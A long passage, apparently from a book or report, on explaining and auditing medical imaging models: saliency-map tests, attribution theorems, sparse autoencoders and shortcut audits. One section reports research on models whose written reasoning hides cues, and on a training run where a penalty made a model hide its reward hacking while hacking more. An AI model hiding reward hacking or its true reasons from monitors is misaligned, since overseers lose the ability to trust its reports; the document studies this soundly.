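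### Which form of the claim survives

In these experiments, the weak form of the claim, that the most accurate known models are opaque, holds for ImageNet photographs, mammograms and heart ultrasound. The CUB results also fit it, since species accuracy fell from 72% to 43% when Saralajew and colleagues restricted the concept detectors to 33-pixel patches. Sudoku boards are an exception, although the readable model had more detailed training data.

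Whether the models described here refute the strong form depends on how much of a model has to be readable. All of them use an opaque network to get from pixels to patches of evidence, prototypes, concepts or tissue. If every step has to be readable, none of them is a counterexample, and the strong form remains neither proved nor refuted.

A weaker requirement is that the opaque part produces something a person can check against the image, and that the answer depends only on that. By that standard, the strong form looks wrong for tasks in which people can list everything that matters. The rules of Sudoku are such a list, and the tissues of the retina may come close, though De Fauw's system would still have to perform as well as an opaque one. Rudin's claim about "some forms of interpretability" is plausible for these tasks. Nobody has a comparable list for the faint patterns in a mammogram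 that precede a cancer by five years, and the readable model still performs worse on that task.

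## Tests of explanations added to a finished model

Mirai predicts breast cancer better than the more readable AsymMirai, so a hospital that puts accuracy first will choose Mirai, even though nobody can follow its calculation. Developers often try to compensate for such opacity by adding a post hoc explanation, which for images is usually a saliency map. The map can mislead people if it isn't faithful to the model's calculation.

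### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient, which is how fast the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The computer calculates this much as it calculates gradients in training, but for changes to the pixels instead of the parameters.

A convolutional unit slides the weights −3, 5, −3 along the row of six pixels from the earlier example, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, and the score is its largest response, 45. Brightening the third pixel by one raises the score by 5, brightening either of its neighbours by one lowers it by 3, and the other pixels have no effect. Heatmaps often show only the size of each effect, which here gives 0, 3, 5, 3, 0, 0.

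The two neighbours are black and add nothing to the 45. They appear on the map only because the score would change if they were brighter. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's own value gives a different map, 0, 0, 45, 0, 0, 0, which adds up to the score. But that map leaves out the dark neighbours, which also matter because the score would drop to 18 if both were as bright as the third pixel. So even for a model with three weights, two reasonable methods mark different pixels as important.

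Grad-CAM, probably the most popular method in medical imaging, starts from the last convolutional layer. Each learned feature in that layer has a small grid of values that shows where in the image it occurs and how strongly. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each grid, uses that average α as the grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids A and replaces negative totals with zero:

heatmap = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

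Suppose a classifier has two features on a grid of two by two positions, with average gradients of 0.5 and −1:

| Position | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| top right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| bottom left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| bottom right | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

The strongest evidence in this image is at the bottom right and counts against the diagnosis, but the heatmap is blank there. The heatmap is also coarse. A typical network has a seven-by-seven grid, so on a chest X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each grid position is 5 centimetres wide. Software stretches the grid over the image and smooths it, so a one-centimetre nodule ends up under a blob several times its size.

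### Scrambling the weights

Both methods produce a picture for any network, even an untrained one, so a plausible picture is weak evidence that it explains what the network learned. A network stores what it has learned in its parameters, so a map that explains this has to change when the parameters do. To test whether maps do change, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights with random numbers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), both cumulatively from layer to layer and in one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorize, and checked whether its maps differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

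Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed. Guided backpropagation drops negative values at each step of the gradient calculation, which makes its maps look crisp. The maps looked much the same for a network with scrambled weights, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines in a picture without any trained model. A doctor who saw a sharp outline of the heart on such a map might wrongly conclude that the network had recognised the heart.

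The test has its own weakness. Maps can stay similar after scrambling because of what is in the picture, even if the method depends on the model. In the row of pixels, if random weights of 2, −1 and 4 replace the original ones, the largest response is 36 and the map becomes 2, 1, 4, 0, 0, 0. The third pixel still has the highest value because it is the only bright pixel in the row, and any filter with a positive weight will respond most strongly near it.

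*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) dealt with this by putting two objects, such as a digit and a shape, into each image and training one network to name one object and a second network to name the other. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, so its earlier failure is weaker evidence against it than it seemed.

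Researchers still use the original tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends them to networks that find several objects in one picture. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a new image classifier whose maps changed a great deal when its weights were scrambled, though less by one measure of similarity than by another. Passing the tests shows that a map depends on the model, but not that it depicts how the model works, since a picture drawn from the digits of the model's parameters would also pass.

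### Radiologists' outlines

Another approach compares the maps with what experts see. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Adriel Saporta and colleagues tested seven methods against outlines radiologists had drawn around abnormalities. They measured overlap, which is the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the area covered by either. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 33%. They also counted how often the map's highest point fell inside the outline. Other radiologists outlined the same images to show how well people agree.

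Grad-CAM generally came closest to the outlines, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap was widest for abnormalities with small or complicated shapes, as expected from a grid of large cells. Maps also tended to be better when the network was more confident. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma diagnosis, cites a similar result by Arun and colleagues, who tested eight methods on X-rays with pneumonia or a collapsed lung and concluded that using such maps in medicine needs more scrutiny.

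A poor match between a map and human reasoning may be the fault of either the map or the network. Suppose a network detects collapsed lungs by the tube that doctors insert to treat them. A faithful map would highlight the tube and score badly, while an unfaithful one that always highlighted the lungs might score well. *Saliency-Bench*, a benchmark for such methods, aims for maps that highlight the regions with the most influence on the prediction and also agree with human reasoning. A map can do both only if the network uses the same regions as people do, and people often need the map to find out whether it does.

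Some tests therefore use no experts. The computer hides most of the image, restores the pixels in the order the map ranks them, and records how quickly the network's original score returns. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports such a test on chest X-rays. The best method, a variant of integrated gradients (which averages the gradient over many steps from a blank image to the real one), scored 0.735. Grad-CAM, which had agreed best with radiologists, scored only 0.594, lower than the 0.683 for a random mask.

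This result probably has more to do with the test than with Grad-CAM. Pixels scattered at random may give the network a rough view of the whole chest, while Grad-CAM uncovers only one patch of it. The scores contradicted the researchers' visual impression and a related measure, and they advise caution with the metric. Nobody has a set of correct maps that could settle such disagreements.

### What two theorems rule out

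Some limits apply no matter how well a test is designed. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved the best-known one in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). An attribution method gives each input a number for its share in the output. Many methods are complete, meaning the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the output for a blank image or an average case. Many are also linear, meaning the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Integrated gradients and the widely used SHAP method have both properties.

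A model might compute a risk score from a single input, the dose of a drug. If the score is 0 at the baseline of zero milligrams and 4 at the patient's dose of 10 milligrams, any complete method must give the dose an attribution of 4. But the score may rise steadily with the dose, or it may climb to 6 at 8 milligrams and then fall. A higher dose would raise the patient's score in the first case and lower it in the second, but the attribution is the same.

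The theorem generalises this to models with many inputs. For any attribution to an input and any behaviour of the model near the patient's actual value, a rich enough class of models, such as neural networks, contains a model with exactly that behaviour and that attribution under every complete and linear method. Someone with only the attribution therefore can't do better than random guessing at whether increasing the input would raise or lower the output.

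This is a worst-case result, and explanations may be more reliable for the networks people actually train. It also doesn't cover plain gradients or Grad-CAM, which are not complete in this sense. For the patient, it is simpler to run the model again with a dose of 11 milligrams. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend choosing a concrete question and then evaluating the model repeatedly. This is harder with scans, because replacing a suspicious spot with convincing healthy tissue is itself difficult.

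*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit on ranking inputs by importance. If two neighbouring pixels almost always have the same brightness, two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying on the left pixel and the other on the right. A faithful ranking has to put the left pixel first for one model and the right pixel first for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, and a complete ranking (here, one without ties) has to put one of the pixels first. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable and complete. The core of the proof takes four lines, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

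The effect can be large in tables. For boosted trees, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the attributions of two columns with correlation ρ. The ratio is about 5 when ρ is 0.9, although experiments showed that the formula needed a correction. Pixels are at least as vulnerable to the problem, because neighbouring pixels are nearly always correlated. A map could avoid misleading readers by treating such pixels as tied, but it would show less detail.

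### Where, but not what

Rudin's objection would apply even to a map that passed every test. She argues that knowing which part of an image a network uses doesn't reveal what the network does with that part. In her example, a photograph of a husky yields nearly the same map for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute", so the map doesn't explain why the network would choose one label over the other.

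When a heatmap highlights a patch over the upper left lung on an X-ray, the network may have found a nodule there, found a healed rib fracture or mistaken a blood vessel for a growth. The radiologist has to guess which, and will probably choose whatever makes medical sense. A prototype network at least shows which training image the patch resembles, although that resemblance can be misleading too.

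Rudin accepts that a map can show which parts of an image the network does not use. A map that highlights the corner of an X-ray, where there is no lung, is a good reason to investigate. This makes maps more useful to a developer looking for errors than to a doctor deciding whether to believe a diagnosis. Experiments with doctors have tested the second use directly.

### Splitting a network's activity into features

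Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find out what concepts a network represents. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so its value is hard to interpret. Researchers suspected that networks store concepts as combinations of units, which would let them represent more concepts than they have units.

In a hypothetical layer with three units, fluid in the chest adds to units 1 and 2, a pacemaker adds to units 1 and 3, and a fracture adds to units 2 and 3. Suppose an X-ray gives the units the values 5, 3 and 2. The 5 alone has no clear meaning, but the three values together equal 3 × (1, 1, 0) + 2 × (1, 0, 1), or three parts fluid, two parts pacemaker and no fracture.

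In a real network nobody knows these combinations in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns them from the internal values x that the main network produces for many inputs. It turns x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. In the simplest version, training minimises

squared error of the rebuilt x + λ × sum of the feature strengths

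where a larger λ forces the autoencoder to use fewer features at a time. People, or a language model, then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name.

*PSF-Med* (2026) examines why some answers from MedGemma, a model that answers questions about medical images, flip when the user rewords the question. A saliency map would help little here, because the image is the same both times. The paper applies an autoencoder with about 16,000 features to a layer of the model. Only about 77 features are active for each word piece, and they account for 99.46% of the variation in the layer's values.

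In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) took the long list of numbers that a large pretrained network produces for each scan and replaced it with sparse features, which a language model then described in words. Rebuilding the original numbers from these features gave an R² of up to 0.941, so at least about 6% of the variation was lost. With only ten features, simple prediction tasks kept up to 87.8% of their performance.

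Ten named features are few enough for a doctor to check. But 87.8% is the best case, and the missing performance depends on something that the ten features don't capture. The 6% of the variation that the autoencoder discards may also matter, because a small lesion changes little in a scan and its traces could easily be in that part. The names are themselves post hoc explanations. A feature that a language model calls "pleural effusion" might respond to the drainage tube instead, and good performance can't rule this out, since concept models with meaningless random concepts were nearly as accurate as those with named ones.

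### From full explanation to monitoring

Most work on sparse autoencoders concerns language models, with mixed success. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay overview, describes high hopes after the first results in 2023. By 2025, different teams had obtained different features from the same model, and features with neat names had turned out to be vague. One that seemed to stand for God, for instance, might respond to any solemn text and sometimes to text unrelated to religion. In practical tasks such as lie detection, the features generally did no better than simpler methods.

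In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic continued to work on the technique, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) present a new variant that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

Autoencoders may be less necessary than people thought. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire reported that single units in modern language models are mostly readable. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or the negative side of a unit's output) have one main function. Some researchers at OpenAI compared this finding to the field's great discoveries. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls it an important update but partly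 overstated, since the 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% that people quoted as the earlier figure. Knowing the main function of most units would also not explain how billions of connections between them combine to produce an answer.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced on 3 December 2026 that it too had changed direction over the past year (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team used to aim for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms, by breaking the network into readable components and describing how they interact, but this has proved difficult. It now concentrates on work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved and monitoring its internal activity for signs of trouble. Tools that translate this activity into text are improving, and Anthropic already uses monitors based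 on them, but it does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

A monitor can warn of certain kinds of failure without explaining an ordinary diagnosis, so monitoring is a more modest goal than showing why a model called a scan cancerous. The teams that have worked hardest to explain opaque networks after training do not expect a full explanation soon.

### Reasons that the model writes itself

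Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and those that accept images can do so for a scan. Unlike a saliency map, these written steps can be part of the calculation, because the model processes them when it produces the answer. But each word also depends on internal values that never appear as text, and these may affect the answer in ways the written reasoning doesn't show.

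Researchers can test this by planting a cue in the prompt. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Siegel and Turpin describe an experiment in which prompts contained a remark such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is A", and training rewarded models for agreeing with the remark. Ordinary models learned to pick A and then argued for it on its merits, mostly without mentioning the professor. Models first trained to acknowledge such influences still followed the cues but almost always mentioned them. Training can therefore make written reasoning more faithful, at least for the kinds of cue tested.

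Most models are bad at adjusting their reasoning on request, which is some comfort. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, researchers gave more than 13 models instructions such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1% and were mostly below 10%, compared with 37.8% to 69.3% when the instruction applied to the final answer. But Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out before this test existed, has more control over its reasoning than any other current model. Models that fail the test may also still omit reasons for their answers.

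Training can also make reasoning less faithful without anyone intending it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng, describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that penalized reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended. The penalty accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

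By a rough calculation, if there were 1,000 hacks at the beginning, the model's reasoning mentioned 888 of them and left out 112. With 26% more hacks at the end, it would mention about 801 and leave out about 459. Someone who relied on the reasoning would see a decline of about 10%, although hacking had increased and unmentioned hacks had quadrupled. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty is the likely cause of the change. This was one small experiment, and it did not involve medical images or driving.

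Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google also urges other companies in its report to keep reasoning readable. The same concern would apply to a hospital supplier that trained a model to give reasons radiologists find convincing, because such training rewards persuasive text whether or not it matches what produced the diagnosis.

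Even without such pressure, models' written reasoning may reveal less as they improve, because they can do more of the reasoning internally. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

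## Audits: what medical imaging models turned out to use

People can test a model from outside even when they can't rely on its explanations. They can run it on images from another hospital, change one detail of an image and see whether the output changes, or check whether the images contain information that nobody meant the model to have. These audits have repeatedly found shortcuts in medical imaging models, which are cues that predict the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. They have also found signals that doctors didn't know existed.

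### The pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient care network in Indiana. They trained a convolutional network with about 7 million parameters on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia on images that the network had not trained on:

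| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The score of 0.931 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai images looks odd, because the model trained on both sources scored far lower on images from either one alone. On those, it did about as well as the model trained only on that source.

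The hospital an image came from helps predict its pneumonia label, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had that label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Most Mount Sinai images showed patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling software there also counted cases in which the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image has an AUC of 0.861, which means that it ranks a random image with the label above a random image without it about 86% of the time. About 92% of the pneumonia images in the combined test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH, so the rule ranks about 73% of these pairs correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital and the order is random, which adds about 13 points.

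A network can apply this rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because many other parts of the image also gave the hospital away. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

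So far this shows only that the information was available. To find out whether a pneumonia model would use it, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every set, and only its division between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
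|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model scored on the usual test and the worse it scored in Indiana. I find this experiment more convincing than the comparison with real pneumonia rates. In that comparison, the model's AUC in Indiana was 0.815, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.89. It was also still the highest score of the three models there. Training on both hospitals made the ordinary test score badly misleading, though it may not have made the model itself worse.

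The problem also occurs within a single hospital. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used different makes of scanner, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

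### COVID-19 models and the letter in the corner

In 2020 many researchers trained models to detect COVID-19 on X-rays that came from one source for infected patients and another for uninfected patients. Any difference between the sources then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020) rebuilt such a training set from 408 positive images, most of them cropped from scientific publications, and the 112,120 NIH images as negatives. Their models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region in Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images also did badly elsewhere, even though those positives and negatives came from the same region.

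DeGrave and colleagues also checked whether the gap arose because the network was too large, but simpler models had the same gap. They then checked whether it arose because some infected patients in Spain had normal-looking lungs, but the gap remained when they counted as positive only images in which a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19.

To find the cues, they then used saliency maps, which often highlighted the markers for left and right, the edges of the image and the shoulders. They also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also often added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

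DeGrave and colleagues tested the suspicions raised by both methods by editing X-rays. When they swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, the model's odds of COVID-19 (the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it) rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four produced a larger rise and none a larger fall. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the odds by a factor of about 700. This evidence doesn't depend on whether the saliency maps were faithful, because it comes from changing the input and measuring the output.

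Testing on data from another hospital would not have exposed every shortcut. The difference in patient positioning, for example, existed in both datasets, so a model that relied on it would keep part of its accuracy in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of disease. They didn't measure that share directly, but it follows if shortcuts explain the half of the performance that was lost and at least some of the half that remained.

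*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review, written a year into the pandemic, that found a lack of clinically usable imaging models for COVID-19. The paper gives shortcuts as a major reason and offers software that screens collections of X-rays for such problems before anyone trains a model on them.

Developers can also train a model to ignore a shortcut, but only if they already know about it. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek and Erion (2020) did this for the direction of the X-ray beam, which can pass through the patient from front to back or from back to front. They used adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the beam direction from the first network's features, and the first network is trained to make that prediction impossible. The resulting pneumonia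 model did better at outside hospitals than a standard one.

### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues used about 680,000 chest X-rays from three collections to train and test networks that predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. When networks were tested on the same collection they were trained on, the AUC was at least 0.97 for every group. On the other collections, it was between 0.91 and 0.98. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans (AUC 0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (AUC 0.81).

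Gichoya and colleagues tried to explain this by predicting race from other facts about the patients, without the images. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, breast density 0.54, and the list of diagnoses at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together reached only 0.65. Networks still scored 0.94 on X-rays with no abnormal findings, and about as well after the researchers cut off the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone. But the AUC was only 0.75 when diseases were equally common in each racial group of the training data, so differences in disease may contribute something, unless the balancing left too few images.

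The researchers then filtered the images to find out what information the networks used to predict race. An image is a sum of gradual changes in brightness, such as the broad outline of the chest, and rapid ones, such as fine texture. A low-pass filter keeps the gradual changes and blurs the image, while a high-pass filter keeps the rapid ones. Networks trained on strongly blurred images still predicted race well. So did networks trained on high-pass images, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.

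Other kinds of damage also left part of the signal:

| Change to the chest X-rays | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| resolution of 160 × 160 pixels or more | above 0.95 |
| added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| blurring | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| covering the regions that saliency maps highlighted | at least 0.67 |
| resolution of 4 × 4 pixels | better than guessing |

In most cases, the model did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with all of it. Developers therefore can't remove the signal by masking one area, and after all these tests nobody could say what the signal was.

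Gichoya and colleagues trained these networks to predict race, so the results don't show that a network trained to find pneumonia uses race. They acknowledge finding no new differences in accuracy between groups, but connect their result to earlier work in which chest X-ray models misclassified Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male ones. Recognising race could plausibly contribute to those errors, but testing this would require varying how strongly race predicts disease in the training data, as Zech and colleagues did with hospitals.

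The finding also doesn't extend to every type of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks given ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex accurately at other institutions, but they predicted race less accurately, and those predictions didn't carry over well between institutions. The networks seemed to predict race mainly from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. This doesn't refute the X-ray result, which held up at other hospitals.

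### Teaching people what a network found in the eye

Ophthalmologists can't tell a man's retina from a woman's. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in two separate groups of new patients. In the larger group, their age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age every time.

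Ophthalmologists looked at heatmaps to see where the information was. For sex, the heatmaps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. However, the heatmaps came from separate networks that were smaller and less powerful than the high-scoring ones, so Poplin and colleagues had located a signal for sex, but not necessarily the one their best networks used.

*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a model that correctly predicted sex from 86.5% of new photographs from its own dataset and 78.6% of photographs from another clinic. At that clinic it was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease in the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, so it probably relied partly on the fovea.

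A heatmap marks a location in an image without describing the feature there. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to find features that people could learn. They trained a network to predict sex from photographs of healthy eyes, then studied heatmaps, along with photographs they had altered to make the network's output more male or more female. They made the heatmaps with Guided Grad-CAM, which had failed the original test with scrambled weights, but they used both the heatmaps and the altered photographs only as a source of ideas. The altered "male" photographs had more vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. From observations like these, they listed 14 measurable differences that might exist between men's and women's eyes.

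The researchers measured all 14 features in 100 new retinal photographs and found significant differences between men and women in nine. Another 400 photographs confirmed five of the nine. In men's eyes, the blood vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker. The differences are small. For example, men had an average of 351 vessel branches and women 335, with a standard deviation of about 60 in each group.

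Delavari and colleagues then showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of retinal photographs and asked which one came from a man. They were right 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of instruction on the new features and practice with feedback, they were right 65.9% of the time. A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs improved by about the same amount, from 52.0% to 66.2%.

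These results are directly comparable to an AUC, which is also the share of such pairs that a model ranks correctly. Delavari's own network scored 0.66 on one set of test images and 0.73 on another, so people did roughly as well after training as that network. But Poplin's networks scored 0.97, and most of what they used is still unidentified. Delavari and colleagues mention another study that combined measurements chosen by experts and reached an accuracy of 77.9%, which is closer to Poplin's result but still well below it. Every group that practised with feedback was also told about the features, so part of the improvement may have come from the practice alone.

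### Generated images of moles

Vessel length can be measured in retinal images, but many other visual differences are hard to measure. Auditors can instead have a generative network alter an image until the model's answer changes, then ask doctors what is different. The most thorough audit of this type, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023), examined five models that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, including two smartphone apps.

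For each photograph, the generative network made one version that the model classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. The network was trained to change only features that moved the model's output in the intended direction. Two dermatologists, who didn't know which version was which, compared thousands of such pairs and wrote down every difference they saw.

Many of the findings were reassuring. The most common difference for all five models was how dark the mole was, which dermatologists also consider. Several models also responded to the number of colours in a mole or to irregular patterns of pigment. But the skin around the mole also affected the models' answers, including its hair, brown spots and grooves. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin went with a malignant answer in all five models. This effect was most prominent in a model trained only on light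 skin, which may help explain why such models do worse on dark skin.

The dermatologists also noticed that some versions were pinker all over. DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of this directly by shifting the colour of 20,260 photographs. Making the pictures pinker shifted one model's answers towards benign and one app's towards malignant, as the generated images had suggested. A different lamp or camera setting could therefore change the result. A saliency map would hardly reveal this, because the tint covers the whole image.

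Agreement with experts was a poor guide to accuracy in this audit. One of the apps agreed best with the dermatologists about which version of an image looked more like melanoma, but other models made better predictions.

The method can reveal only features that the generative network is able to draw and that doctors notice, so a subtle change that strongly affects the output may go unrecorded. A broader panel might notice more. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) applied a similar technique to eye photographs and chest X-rays and had medical, technical and social experts discuss each change. It reports associations that technical or clinical experts alone would probably have missed.

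### Models that read scans and write reports

Vision-language models take a scan and a written question and answer in words. Auditing them requires different tests because they can draw on the text as well as the image. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a narrative review, describes a test by Huppertz and colleagues of GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model, on 206 radiological images. GPT-4V's first diagnosis was right for 8.3% of the images when it received only the image, and for 29.1% when the prompt also described the patient's condition. In 412 answers, it reported 258 findings that were not in the images.

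We can't infer much about current models from those scores, but comparing answers with and without clinical information is still useful. Radiologists also do better when they know the patient's history, so improving with this information isn't necessarily a fault. The worry is that a model might infer the diagnosis from the text and then describe a scan to match. Giving the model the text without the image, or with another patient's image, would test for this more directly. The MedGemma experiments are a related test, because the model's answers flipped after a rewording while the scan stayed the same.

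### How the faults got through, and what could still get through

Developers usually test a model on images set aside from the same sources as the training data. The pneumonia model and the COVID-19 models all did well on that test because the set-aside images contained the same shortcuts. The models' opacity made the shortcuts harder to find, since nobody could look through 7 million parameters and find one that stood for the hospital. Similar faults were easy to see in more readable models. The CT system built on named findings visibly linked calcified arteries to depression, and BagNet's patches showed that anglers' fingers counted as evidence for "tench".

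Opacity hid the shortcuts but didn't create them. The simpler COVID-19 models learned them too, including one that used a weighted sum of features from a network never trained on X-rays. A readable model would probably also use a hospital marker if its inputs included one, but someone could notice this and remove the marker.

Researchers found these faults without fully explaining how any network worked. Zech and colleagues used X-rays from a third source and a training set in which they controlled the pneumonia rates. DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays to move a marker and a pair of shoulders. When someone suspects a specific fault, such experiments give a clearer answer than a heatmap. A hospital could run the simplest of them on its own images before buying a product.

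Audits can't show that a model has no shortcuts beyond those already found. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* illustrates this with networks that each respond to only one kind of shortcut. If such a "detective" can separate the positive images in a dataset from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but none in three collections put together by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, comes from the same Valencia project that supplied DeGrave's Spanish positives, and models trained on those did learn shortcuts. This doesn't contradict the detectives' result, because DeGrave and colleagues took their negative images from a different collection. But a detective that tests only for sharpness can't rule out a shortcut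 involving patients' shoulders.

Developers can prevent an audit by keeping a model secret. Several developers of skin cancer models refused to share them with DeGrave and colleagues, who therefore had to leave out some prominent products. Even a thorough audit describes a model's behaviour across many images, so when the model flags a particular patient's scan, the doctor still can't tell whether the answer came from the lungs or from the marker in the corner.

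## Randomised studies: doctors and patients with opaque models

Researchers don't need to understand how a model calculates its answers to test whether patients do better when doctors use it. They can divide patients at random into two groups, let doctors use the model for only one group, and compare the results. In large groups, random assignment spreads age, illness and everything else almost evenly, so a clear difference in results most likely comes from the model. Researchers can test explanations in much the same way, by giving some doctors only the model's answer and others the answer with an explanation, then comparing which doctors catch more of the model's mistakes.

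### One reader or two

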